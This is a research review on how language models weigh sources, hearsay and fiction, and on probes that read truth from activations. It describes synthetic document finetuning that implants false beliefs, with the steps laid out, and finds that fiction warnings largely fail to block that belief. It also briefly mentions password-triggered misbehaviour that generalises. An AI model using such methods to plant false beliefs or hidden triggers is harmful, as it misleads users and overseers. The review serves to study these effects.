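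A model's refusals to answer can also make changes in trust hard to measure. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave each source a reliability of 0.8. The model declined to answer 46% of the time when the scenario included a source described as Black, compared with 9% for one described as white. When it did answer, it trusted the Black source slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81, so leaving out the refusals would have made the bias appear to run the other way. With refusals counted, average trust was 0.69 for the Black source and 0.78 for the white one.

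### "Someone said that"

Reports also differ in how directly they present information. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) changed only the words that introduced a new fact. The model first estimated the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, then did so again in a separate request with an extra sentence that should make the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a water festival nearby makes rain a less likely explanation. The extra sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

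If an anonymous speaker passes on the fact with probability r and otherwise tells us nothing useful, hearsay should have a smaller effect by the same proportion:

change after hearsay = r × change after learning the fact

The second-to-last column in the table applies this formula to Jhang's results for three models. The other figures are average changes in the expected direction, in percentage points, and the share of estimates that moved the wrong way.

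| Model | Learned | Someone said | Implied r | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 0.89 | 14.6% → 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 0.76 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 0.79 | 9.2% → 11.7% |

Hearsay reduced the change by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of 15 model set-ups and had no clear effect in the other two. There is no human standard for how large the reduction should be, so these figures don't show whether the models trusted the anonymous speaker too much.

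The details don't fit a simple discount, though. A discount would shrink every change without reversing any, but more estimates moved the wrong way after hearsay. A discount should also affect supporting and opposing facts equally, but for OLMo, hearsay cut the effect of supporting facts from 14.4 points to 4.7 and left the effect of opposing facts at about 26.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 small and medium-sized models accepted false facts, such as that London is the capital of France, when they were worded in 19 different ways. Appeals to an authority were more persuasive than average, while "my brother believes" and "might be" were less persuasive. These differences make sense as responses to what the wording indicates about the claim's source and certainty.

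But formal language, the tone an adult uses with a child, and commands such as "remember that" were also more persuasive than average, and none of these is evidence. "Suppose that" was persuasive as well, but a model that accepts a supposition may be following the request. The study used only false statements, so it can't measure sensitivity.

Some languages mark hearsay in the verb. In Turkish, the past-tense ending *-DI* usually suggests direct knowledge or commitment, and *-mIş* suggests that the speaker inferred the event or heard about it. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that began with a trustworthy source, such as a text message from the council, or a less trustworthy one, such as a neighbour. When people used one of these two endings, they chose *-DI* 68% of the time for trustworthy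 sources and 52% of the time for less trustworthy ones.

Most of the ten models showed no reliable shift like this. Like people, Gemma-3-27B used *-DI* less often (88.9%, down from 98.5%), but Orbita, a Turkish model, used it more often (81.5%, up from 67.5%). This test measures how models write about sources, so a model might choose the wrong ending and still give the source appropriate weight when judging a claim.

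### From invented scenarios to real news

Invented scenarios prevent a model from recalling the answer, but they also supply information that real news leaves out. A real report about a bridge doesn't list the reporter's last eight stories with a verdict on each, and it may not reveal that two newspapers relied on the same press release. If a model ignores a track record in its prompt, we have little reason to expect it to use one that it must work out for itself. Good results are weaker evidence of how a model would judge real news. GPT-6 Sol's perfect response to the records shows that it can use a stated record, but it might still misjudge a real newspaper.

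*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this second problem is serious. Models changed their beliefs barely more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones, and a source's popularity affected them slightly more than its reliability. The correlation between belief change and reliability was only 0.09 using outside ratings of the sources, but 0.46 using the models' own ratings. The models applied their opinions of sources to some extent, but those opinions were often wrong. In the binder scenarios, by contrast, several models had the right opinion but didn't apply it.

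The binder prompts also contain a genre cue, because they tell the model to use only the "supplied fictional case". The words are the same in every version, so they can't explain why an answer changes when the observers exchange records. They could still affect how much it changes, if a model treats fictional cases, but not news reports, as logic puzzles. Nobody appears to have repeated the test without the word "fictional". The experiments don't show where any of these habits came from, so there is no evidence that models learned from fiction to neglect track records.

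The invented claims were also about equally plausible, whereas real news often conflicts with what a model has learned. Three copies led phi4 to accept 90% of lies about invented people, but only 24% of lies about familiar facts. Repetition may therefore have the most effect when news is about people and places the model has never encountered, such as a county engineer and a small bridge.

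## Training on documents labelled as fiction

No published study seems to have compared how models trained with and without novels judge news. In the closest experiments, researchers further trained models on documents whose claims were clearly labelled as false or fictional, and the models usually treated those claims as true anyway.

### How researchers implant a false belief

The standard method is synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on generated documents that present a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used these steps:

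1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model thought of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then wrote and revised 40,000 of them.
3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained an assistant, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text, as in pretraining.
4. They questioned the assistant without showing it any of the documents.

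The assistants repeated the claims, used them in practical tasks, and usually defended them when another model argued against them. Claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were harder to implant.

Slocum and colleagues also put a disclaimer at the top of every document. One version called the document "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened the models' belief only in the most obviously false claims, even though the models easily recognised that such documents were false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

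### Negation Neglect

In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues tested much stronger warnings. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated documents that presented it as true. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) mentions Reddit threads in which users argue about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

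They then added several sentences before and after each document saying that its contents were false. One of the Sheeran warnings called the story "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions, some of which tested whether it would keep to the claim under pressure. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

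| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no extra training | 15.3% |

During training, the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase in belief. The result was similar when the researchers also put a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. But the original model mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings.

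Two changes to the documents worked better. When the warnings also gave the correct facts, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, the belief rate was 39.9%. When the researchers wrote new documents that put the negation inside the sentence ("Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold"), the belief rate was 0% for one claim and 7% for another.

The 7% rate was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, a man the researchers invented, is a dentist. The model denied this when answering open questions but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. Thousands of documents denying that Holloway was a dentist had linked his name with the word. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

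"The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" deny the same claim, but the models believed it only after training on the first. Repeated denials might make a sensible reader suspicious too. Someone who had never heard of Holloway might wonder why anyone kept insisting that he wasn't a dentist. But as a commenter on the paper pointed out, this is no reason to treat the two wordings differently.

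### When the label says "fiction"

The researchers also tried four other kinds of label on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, including labels that called the claim fictional, gave it a 3% probability of being true, or attributed it to an unreliable source. The belief rate rose from an average of 12.0% to above 97% with every kind of label. A model that took the probability label literally would have believed the claim about 3% of the time.

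Penman got a similar result with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. After training on documents with warnings, the model treated the claims as false in only about 9% of its answers, compared with an average of about 15% after training on documents without warnings. So the warnings didn't make it more likely to reject the claims. Most of the difference came from the dentist claim, where results varied widely between runs.

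A genre label can therefore fail to limit what a model learns, even if the model understands the label when it reads it. The result is weaker evidence about fiction itself, because the documents read like news articles and forum threads about a real event. Only the label marked them as fiction, and the model may have followed the genre cues for fact, which made up most of the text. To test this, someone could train one model on short stories about Sheeran's victory and another on news reports of it, both without labels. If the stories produced much less belief, that would show that models learn differently from text that reads like fiction.

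The experiments test whether a model believes a claim it was trained on, not how it judges news, and the training documents have no particular plot. So the results don't show that the plots of novels or films make a model doubt a real event that resembles them.

### Why the warnings fail

Mayne and colleagues argue that models have a built-in tendency to represent such claims as true. They tested this in two phases, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

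In the first phase, they trained Qwen3.5-35B on the documents with repeated warnings and on its own earlier answers to 150 questions about the claim. Those answers either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while still denying the eruption. Its loss on new documents of the same kind, a measure of prediction error, fell from 2.00 to 1.12. Training on the documents alone also gave 1.12, so the model didn't need to believe the claim to predict them well.

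In the second phase, the researchers removed the 150 questions and continued training on the documents. The model had previously fit the documents without believing them, but its belief rate now rose quickly. The researchers call this a partial explanation because they don't know where the tendency to believe the documents comes from.

Another explanation is that the model fails to treat the label as a condition. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, an online essay, compares the problem to training a model to misbehave only when it sees a password. Some models trained this way also misbehave without the password. Similarly, a model might learn "Sheeran won" instead of "in documents with this warning, Sheeran won".

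Two results suggest that a model can learn the condition if it is presented in the right form. Slocum and colleagues trained an assistant on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once they removed the instruction, the assistant no longer acted as if it believed the false facts. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs. In a short unpublished experiment, Mayne and colleagues put a description of the claim in the user's message and had the assistant reply with a whole document. They did not train the model to predict the user's message. This setup prevented any belief in the claim.

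In both cases, the model already had the false claim in its prompt, so it could predict the text that followed without changing its beliefs. This can't be the full explanation, because one of Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers also summarised the false claims, yet it had little effect on the more plausible claims. The chat format may matter too, since the instruction to pretend worked less well at the top of ordinary documents.

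Penman changed the training process instead of the text. A model's weights change slightly after each batch of training documents, and Penman built a small add-on network that edits those changes. To train the add-on, Penman had one copy of the model read documents with a note saying they were fictional and answer questions about them. The add-on then learned to edit the weight changes so that a second copy, which never saw the note, would give the same answers.

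Penman then used the add-on with new documents that had no warnings. The model treated their claims as fictional or planted in about 91% of its answers, averaged over two versions of the add-on. With the version that marks claims simply as fictional, the share ranged from 76% to 94% depending on the claims. Even a small model can therefore retain the information that a claim is fictional, but ordinary training on a label doesn't reliably produce this result. The add-on stayed active throughout the long training runs, so this doesn't show that the effect would last without it.

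### Why models don't believe in Hogwarts

Several commenters objected that if models ignore labels on fiction, they should have learned from novels that Hogwarts is a real school. This is a good objection, because leading assistants don't make that mistake.

One of the researchers replied that the training data also contains many documents that describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. These resemble the negations that worked, since "Hogwarts is a fictional school" puts the correction in the same sentence as the claim. The researcher also recalled an experiment that mixed equal numbers of documents that supported a claim and documents that denied it in the same sentence that stated it. The belief rate ended up near zero for the more far-fetched claims.

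Pretraining also mixes far more kinds of text than finetuning. A commenter suggested that a model can't adopt one novel's claims as general facts without getting worse at predicting the rest of its training text. If it learned that London has a secret street of wizards' shops, it would get worse at predicting travel guides and maps. In the finetuning experiments, thousands of documents repeated one claim, with little text about the real race to contradict them.

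This could be tested by training a modern model almost entirely on novels. According to Roland and So, OpenAI trained its first GPT model, in 2018, on about 7,000 novels. The training data included no encyclopedia that identified which characters were invented. That model was too weak to answer most questions, but a modern one trained the same way could show how much of a model's ability to distinguish fact from fiction comes from nonfiction about fiction.

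Pretraining doesn't steadily improve a model's ability to judge whether claims are true either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of claims that were obviously true or false, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they merely sounded true.

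A commenter asked about a possible natural case, a well-known novel in which Sheeran wins a medal and which nobody has corrected. The researchers had considered tests of this kind and tried one with retracted scientific papers, which often have a retraction notice at the top but are otherwise unchanged. In some rough early trials, a model repeated a paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper. This looks like Negation Neglect, but the model might also have been trained on copies from before the retraction.

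Futurism described a hoax that raises the same difficulty. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström published papers about an invented disease, "bixonimania", and included references to *Star Trek* and *The Lord of the Rings* as obvious signs of a joke. Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity still told users that the disease was real. They may have learned this in training or found the papers by searching the web, and these would be different causes of the error.

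In one case, a model did reject a claim as fictional. A member of Mayne's team trained Kimi K2.5, a large open model, on documents saying that a magnitude 9 earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The documents had no warnings, and the researcher found no obvious mention of fiction in them. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning but dismissed it as fictional, for example as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. Adding warnings to the documents didn't noticeably increase this behaviour.

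This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a model doubting an event because it resembles a film. It is only an anecdote, and the researcher thinks the training was probably too weak to implant the claim fully. The model may also have rejected the earthquake because it contradicted everything else it had learned about San Francisco, then named the film to explain where the claim came from. Researchers could test this by implanting claims about two equally unlikely disasters, only one of which is the subject of a famous film.

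### How general the effect is

Mayne and colleagues found Negation Neglect in every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But in an online discussion of the paper, Vladimir Ivanov points out that the effect of repeated warnings was weaker with fewer training steps. He expects later studies to find somewhat smaller effects, as often happens after a striking first result. When the researchers trained models on examples of bad behaviour with a warning not to copy it, the warning reduced the behaviour. Ivanov puts the remaining effect at roughly 20% to 80%.

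Finetuning also differs from pretraining in ways that could exaggerate the effect. Researchers usually start with a finished assistant, train only a small set of added weights, and use documents that are much more alike than ordinary text. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that its synthetic documents at one point contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times, and that gpt-oss-120b ended 2% to 10% of its answers in gibberish after this kind of training.

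Mayne and colleagues varied the number of added weights and got stable results, though they couldn't test very large numbers. They think models may ignore such labels because the labels are rare in training data. If so, a model that had seen many labelled falsehoods during pretraining might learn to use the labels. A small-scale test of this idea gave mixed or negative results.

### Telling real names from invented ones

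Synthetic documents can also affect beliefs about things they never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this reality drift. They designed a test that asks whether a named thing is real or fictional, starts the model's answer with "It is", and compares the probabilities of the next word:

p = P("real") ÷ [P("real") + P("fictional")]

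separation = average p for real things − average p for fictional things

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used this test on Qwen3-8B. They paired 24 famous fictional names with real ones of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College, and did the same with 24 names they had made up, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy River. A separation of 1 means the model tells real names from fictional ones perfectly, and 0 means it can't tell them apart. They averaged the results for 25 copies of the model, each trained on documents about one false fact. None of these documents had a fiction label.

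| Names tested | Model | Real things | Fictional things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction | After finetuning | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly invented | After finetuning | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The original model separated famous fiction from reality almost perfectly, and finetuning weakened this ability only slightly. Finetuning weakened the model's judgment of newly invented names much more. The model can recognise Hogwarts from many books and articles, but it can judge an invented name such as the Ondari River only from the name itself and the fact that the name is unfamiliar.

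Finetuning seems to have made the model more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real. The average p for invented things moved about a third of the way from its starting value to 1. The average for the real things paired with them, including obscure ones such as the village of Ravenglass, moved by the same proportion. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in criterion than a loss of knowledge, although the change for real things is so small that it could be chance. A greater tendency to accept unfamiliar names would be the opposite of Gemini's mistake with GPT-5, when it treated an unfamiliar product name as a sign of fiction.

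Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model on documents about roughly 1,000 false facts. They stated each fact in a prompt before its document and didn't train the model to predict the prompt. The model's separation for invented names was 0.842, much better than 0.620, even though it had trained on far more falsehoods. As in the unpublished experiment by Mayne and colleagues, stating the claim in the prompt seems to have limited what the model learned from the document.

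Nutter and colleagues found much more damage to a model's judgments about famous fiction. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents about AI models with hidden habits, such as promoting animal welfare. These documents mentioned invented companies and had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but the average p for Harry Potter rose from 0.01 to 0.55. For the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, it rose from 0.03 to 0.53. The two studies used different models and different documents, so it isn't clear why the damage was greater in this one.

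Part of the damage came from finetuning a finished assistant. When Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the same documents and then added the weight changes to the assistant, p was 0.25 for Harry Potter and 0.18 for the Tyrell Corporation. When they used this method to implant five of Mayne and colleagues' false claims, it avoided 73% of the reality drift for made-up names. Belief in the claims was still almost as strong, at 82 out of 100 compared with 93 for ordinary finetuning. A model can therefore learn a false claim from such documents without losing as much of its ability to recognise fiction elsewhere.

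## What models represent as true and what they answer

The tests of real and invented names compared the probabilities that a model gave to two answers. Researchers can also use probes to test whether the model's activations represent a claim as true. If a model wrongly calls a strange report false, its activations might still represent the report as true, or they might not separate the report's truth from its style, and these two faults would need different remedies.

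### How a probe reads truth

A linear probe gives each statement a score:

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations recorded as the model reads the statement, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers record h for many statements that they know to be true or false, choose the w and b that best separate the two groups, and test the probe on new statements. They often report the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

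A high AUROC doesn't show what the probe detects. People write "Paris is the capital of France" far more often than "Berlin is the capital of France", so a probe could separate them by familiarity. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) warns that natural text mixes truth with style, topic and word frequency. It therefore uses an artificial world where every subject has one correct attribute and neighbouring statements tend to be right or wrong together, as they are when the same speaker makes both. A model in this world predicts the second statement better if it represents whether the first was true, and true and false statements did become linearly separable. The artificial world can't show whether real models learn truth this way, but if they do, their representation of truth may include an expectation about how reliable the whole text is.

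In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases where a rival cue conflicts with the truth. In one test, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer more likely than the true one. In another, the model was asked to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, so the false answer "[11]" followed the formatting instruction while the true answer "(13)" did not. The third test gave the model a character who privately held a false belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts with some answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. Many published probes therefore track something other than truth, but better training data can reduce the problem.

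In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, then used a probe to score false claims that each figure would have believed. For Charles Darwin, one such claim was that the "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the model played the characters convincingly. The researchers acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

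Von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes failed when a model played characters who reject basic facts, including a wizard from Harry Potter. They tested falsehoods that the model itself produced, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message. The second setup is closer to the cases this report covers, because a chatbot that judges news also reads claims in someone else's text.

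### Statements that are true in fiction

"Peter Pan can fly" is true in the story but not in reality. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model represents fictional truths like this in the same way as ordinary facts. They collected about 1,200 statements of each of four types (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional), half of them true, and 4,000 ethical judgments. For the four types, they recorded the activations of Llama 3.3 70B with each statement presented as the model's own answer to a request for a fact.

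Probes trained on any one type of claim worked well on the others. A probe trained only on facts such as "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" also correctly classified claims that Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers or Tony Stark. The direction it found therefore can't simply represent whether something happened in the real world. If a probe scores a strange news report as true, the model might represent the report as an accurate statement about a film rather than as a real event.

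Familiarity could explain part of this result. Most people who write about Peter Pan write that he flies, so the true statement is also the more familiar one. A harder test would use popular mistakes about fiction, such as the belief that Frankenstein is the monster's name. If a probe's output matched the original work in such cases, familiarity would be a much weaker explanation.

Context also affected the probes. In one test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectation would score close to 1. The probes scored about 0.55. They also did little better than guessing when the model changed a correct answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

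A probe trained on all the types, including both kinds of lying, worked well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some directions for truth in general and others for particular types of truth. When they removed the general directions from the activations, they could still find directions that separated true from false for one type and were close to chance on the rest.

It is less clear that the model uses the general directions. When the researchers added the specific directions to a smaller Llama model's activations as it answered factual questions, its log-probability preference for correct answers rose by 0.05 on average. Adding the general one reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small. The study also didn't vary how much fiction the models were trained on, so it can't show whether fiction shaped any of these directions.

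### Known fiction and unfamiliar names

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares fiction that models probably know with statements about invented things nobody had written about. The first kind includes "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which comes from a well-known cartoon, and the second includes a statement about the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. Neither statement is true of the real world.

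The researchers put 100 statements of one kind before a true statement and asked 21 open models whether the final statement was true, false or neither. They measured the retraction rate, the share of true statements that a model had accepted without the added text but no longer accepted with it. These are the median rates across models for two of the three subjects.

| Statements placed in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
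|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of real names and words | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| From known fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From known fiction and correct within it | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar statements disrupted the models more than famous fiction did, even though the models' training text probably described the fiction as invented. The difference was less clear for the third subject, what medicines treat. Since the researchers measured only true statements, we can't tell whether sensitivity or the criterion changed.

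This may matter for chatbots that search the web. Recent pages contain many names that a model hasn't seen, and Gemini treated some of them as fictional. Many unfamiliar names together might also make a model doubt familiar facts nearby. That is speculation, because the experiment used lists of isolated statements rather than news.

Dies and colleagues also retrained probes with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. In every subject, fewer than 8% of the true statements lost their "true" label. Only the probe's training labels changed in this part of the experiment, and the models read no extra text, so the result does not show that the models' internal beliefs stayed firm while their answers changed.

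Probes that allow only "true" and "false" also handle invented names poorly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that such probes often confidently labelled statements like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as true or false, even with an added method for expressing uncertainty. Their own probe, which added a third category, "neither", did better across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also found that the directions for true and false weren't exact opposites.

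The third signal might mean that the model has no information about a claim, which would be correct for news after the model's knowledge cutoff, or it might just mark odd strings of letters. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing more natural examples, such as facts from after the training period. A report about the Veldin bridge would be a good example, because its only unfamiliar word is the name.

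### Encoding and readout

Brunswik's lens model describes how a judge uses cues, but a language model's answer alone doesn't show where its judgment goes wrong. So Laubrock splits the judge into two lenses: encoding, where the model turns the text into activations, and readout, where it turns those activations into an answer. A probe tests the first lens, and comparing the probe with the model's own answers helps test the second.

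Laubrock applied this to 748 pairs of negated statements. Each pair had a true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and a false one that differed in one fact. The table gives sensitivity (d′) for the probes and for the models' answers. The highest possible value is 4.54, and a negative value means the model tended to answer "True" for the false statements.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after post-training |
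|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but four of the six models used this information poorly when answering. Post-training fixed this in all four. The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False" at all, so their low scores are less certain.

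The base models' answers may have followed association instead. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probe tended to reverse true and false (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43). Its direction apparently reflected whether terms such as Bokaro and India go together, regardless of the word "not". This is an example of the familiarity problem, since a probe can perform very well on simple statements without detecting truth in general. Laubrock didn't check whether the models' answers to individual statements followed this direction.

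To find out where the repair happened, Laubrock copied internal states from a fine-tuned model into its base model. Halfway through the network, copying the states at the few tokens after the statement raised Apertus's d′ from −0.87 to 4.15, the highest possible in that smaller test. Copying the statement's own states at that depth had no effect. This suggests training mostly changed the readout in Apertus. But in OLMo 2, copying the statement's own states at an earlier layer produced up to 82% of the repair, so training had also changed how that model encodes negation.

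The results for authorship were the opposite. Laubrock's probes distinguished human from AI texts, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chats, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' answers was often near zero or negative, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). It fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version, but in only eight of the 18 did it fall with all three wordings of the question.

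The sentences about Bokaro have the same style whether they are true or false, so judging them requires knowing where the city is. Authorship can be judged from the form of a text. A classifier that only counted words, and used no facts about the events described, did as well as the probes or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and nearly perfect scores on the other texts.

Recognising satire or a thriller is more like the authorship task. A model could therefore encode a report's genre well and still use it badly in its answer, much as some models could name the more reliable observer but not use that observer's record. If the model knows relevant facts, it could encode those well too. Finding both in its activations wouldn't show which one produced the answer "false".

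The training data may explain the difference. Laubrock searched 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. The search could have missed some requests, and the comparison doesn't prove that the training data caused the difference. In the experiment described earlier, training on labelled news texts changed one model's answers, but training on the ordinary fine-tuning data didn't reproduce the original decline.

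A probe may not always measure a stable belief behind the model's answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe after a model's first reply, froze it, and tracked its reading after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model kept, so such a probe may partly detect which answer the model has committed to.

### Scoring a claim as true and as false

Another method works without probes or labelled training examples. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how probable a model finds the same statement after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones. They call the difference contrastive factual evidence:

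E = log P(statement | "true" description) − log P(statement | "false" description)

P(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(E + a))

Here a is the log of the prior odds that the statement is true, which is 0 if true and false statements are equally common. The researchers average each log-probability over the statement's tokens, then average the result over five pairs of descriptions.

Rare words make a statement improbable under both descriptions, so subtraction largely removes their effect. These invented figures illustrate this for three wordings of one claim, with a = 0.

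| Wording | After "true" | After "false" | E | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Rare words | −5.0 | −5.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Thriller-like | −5.5 | −5.3 | −0.2 | 45% |

The second version is far less probable than the first but gets the same score. The third gets a different score because this imaginary model assigns a higher probability to thriller prose in false statements than in true ones. Subtraction removes only what the two descriptions share, so any link the model has learned between a genre and falsehood remains. Whether that link should count depends on how reliably the genre indicates falsehood.

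Averaging also makes the scores less extreme. If the first version has ten tokens, its total difference is 4, which would give a 98% chance of truth instead of 60%. Srey and colleagues therefore describe the averaged scores as approximations.

They also show mathematically when the subtraction should help. Suppose the model's errors in the two log-probabilities have the same average, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, and that a is correct. Then

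calibration error ≤ s√(1 − r) ÷ (2√2)

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual share of true statements. With s = 1, the limit is about 0.35 if the errors are unrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. The researchers consider a high correlation plausible because the same model scores the same words twice, but they leave its size an open question.

Tests of the method used 48,680 short statements in eight languages and 12 pairs of base and post-trained models with up to 14 billion parameters. The figures are AUROCs.

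| Method | English | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence alone | 0.725 | 0.644 |
| Asking whether it is true, and comparing "True" with "False" | 0.744 | 0.694 |
| Contrastive score | 0.778 | 0.689 |

In English, the sentence's probability alone achieved much of what the contrastive score did. This makes the familiarity problem serious, because a method that ignores truth can seem moderately accurate at detecting it. The contrast still improved the score. Across all languages, the log-probability scored 0.631 after the "true" description and 0.603 after the "false" one, while the difference between the two scored 0.689.

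The contrastive method also had the lowest average calibration error, 0.115, compared with 0.206 for asking the model directly. But its advantage over the runner-up came mainly from Hindi and Thai, where its AUROCs were only 0.581 and 0.601. A method that scores nearly every claim close to 50% will look well calibrated on a test where half the claims are true, but its scores won't help anyone decide which claims to believe.

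The score depends heavily on the prior odds. When the researchers changed the share of false statements but kept assuming that half were true, the calibration error rose to about 0.4 in the most extreme case. Using the correct share reduced it to as little as 0.04. Nobody has a good estimate of that share for strange news.

A translation keeps the claim and changes all the words, so the fall from 0.778 in English to 0.581 in Hindi shows that the method's judgments depend on wording. To reduce this dependence, Srey and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to give Hindi statements the same E as their English versions, without telling it which statements were true. Its AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.570 to 0.705. Training it to match both log-probabilities, and not just their difference, left the AUROC at 0.571, which is good evidence that the difference contains most of the useful information. They didn't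 try the same training on sober and sensational versions of a claim.

### Measuring the weight of a new report

Probes and contrastive scores can reduce the effect of wording, but for a claim presented on its own, they measure only whether the model already represents it as true. If training has led the model to represent a false claim as true, they may score that claim as true. For an event after the model's cutoff, such as the closure of the Veldin bridge, they can at best measure how plausible the event seems to the model.

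The weight of a report is the change it makes to that starting belief:

weight = log-odds of the claim with the report − log-odds without it

Suppose a model gives the closure a 30% chance before reading anything and 60% after reading the sober report from Marit Olsen. The log-odds rise from −0.85 to 0.41, so the report's weight is about 1.25, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. If the thriller-like report from the same engineer raises the chance only to 45%, its weight is 0.65, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The starting belief is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model treats the two reports.

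A tester could then replace Olsen with an anonymous source, or with someone who has a worse record, and compare the effect with that of changing the style. Contrastive scoring might be especially useful here, because a model that has just read "the county closed the bridge" will assign those words a higher probability whether or not it represents them as true, and subtraction should remove much of that increase. None of these studies of probes and contrastive scores has measured reports this way.
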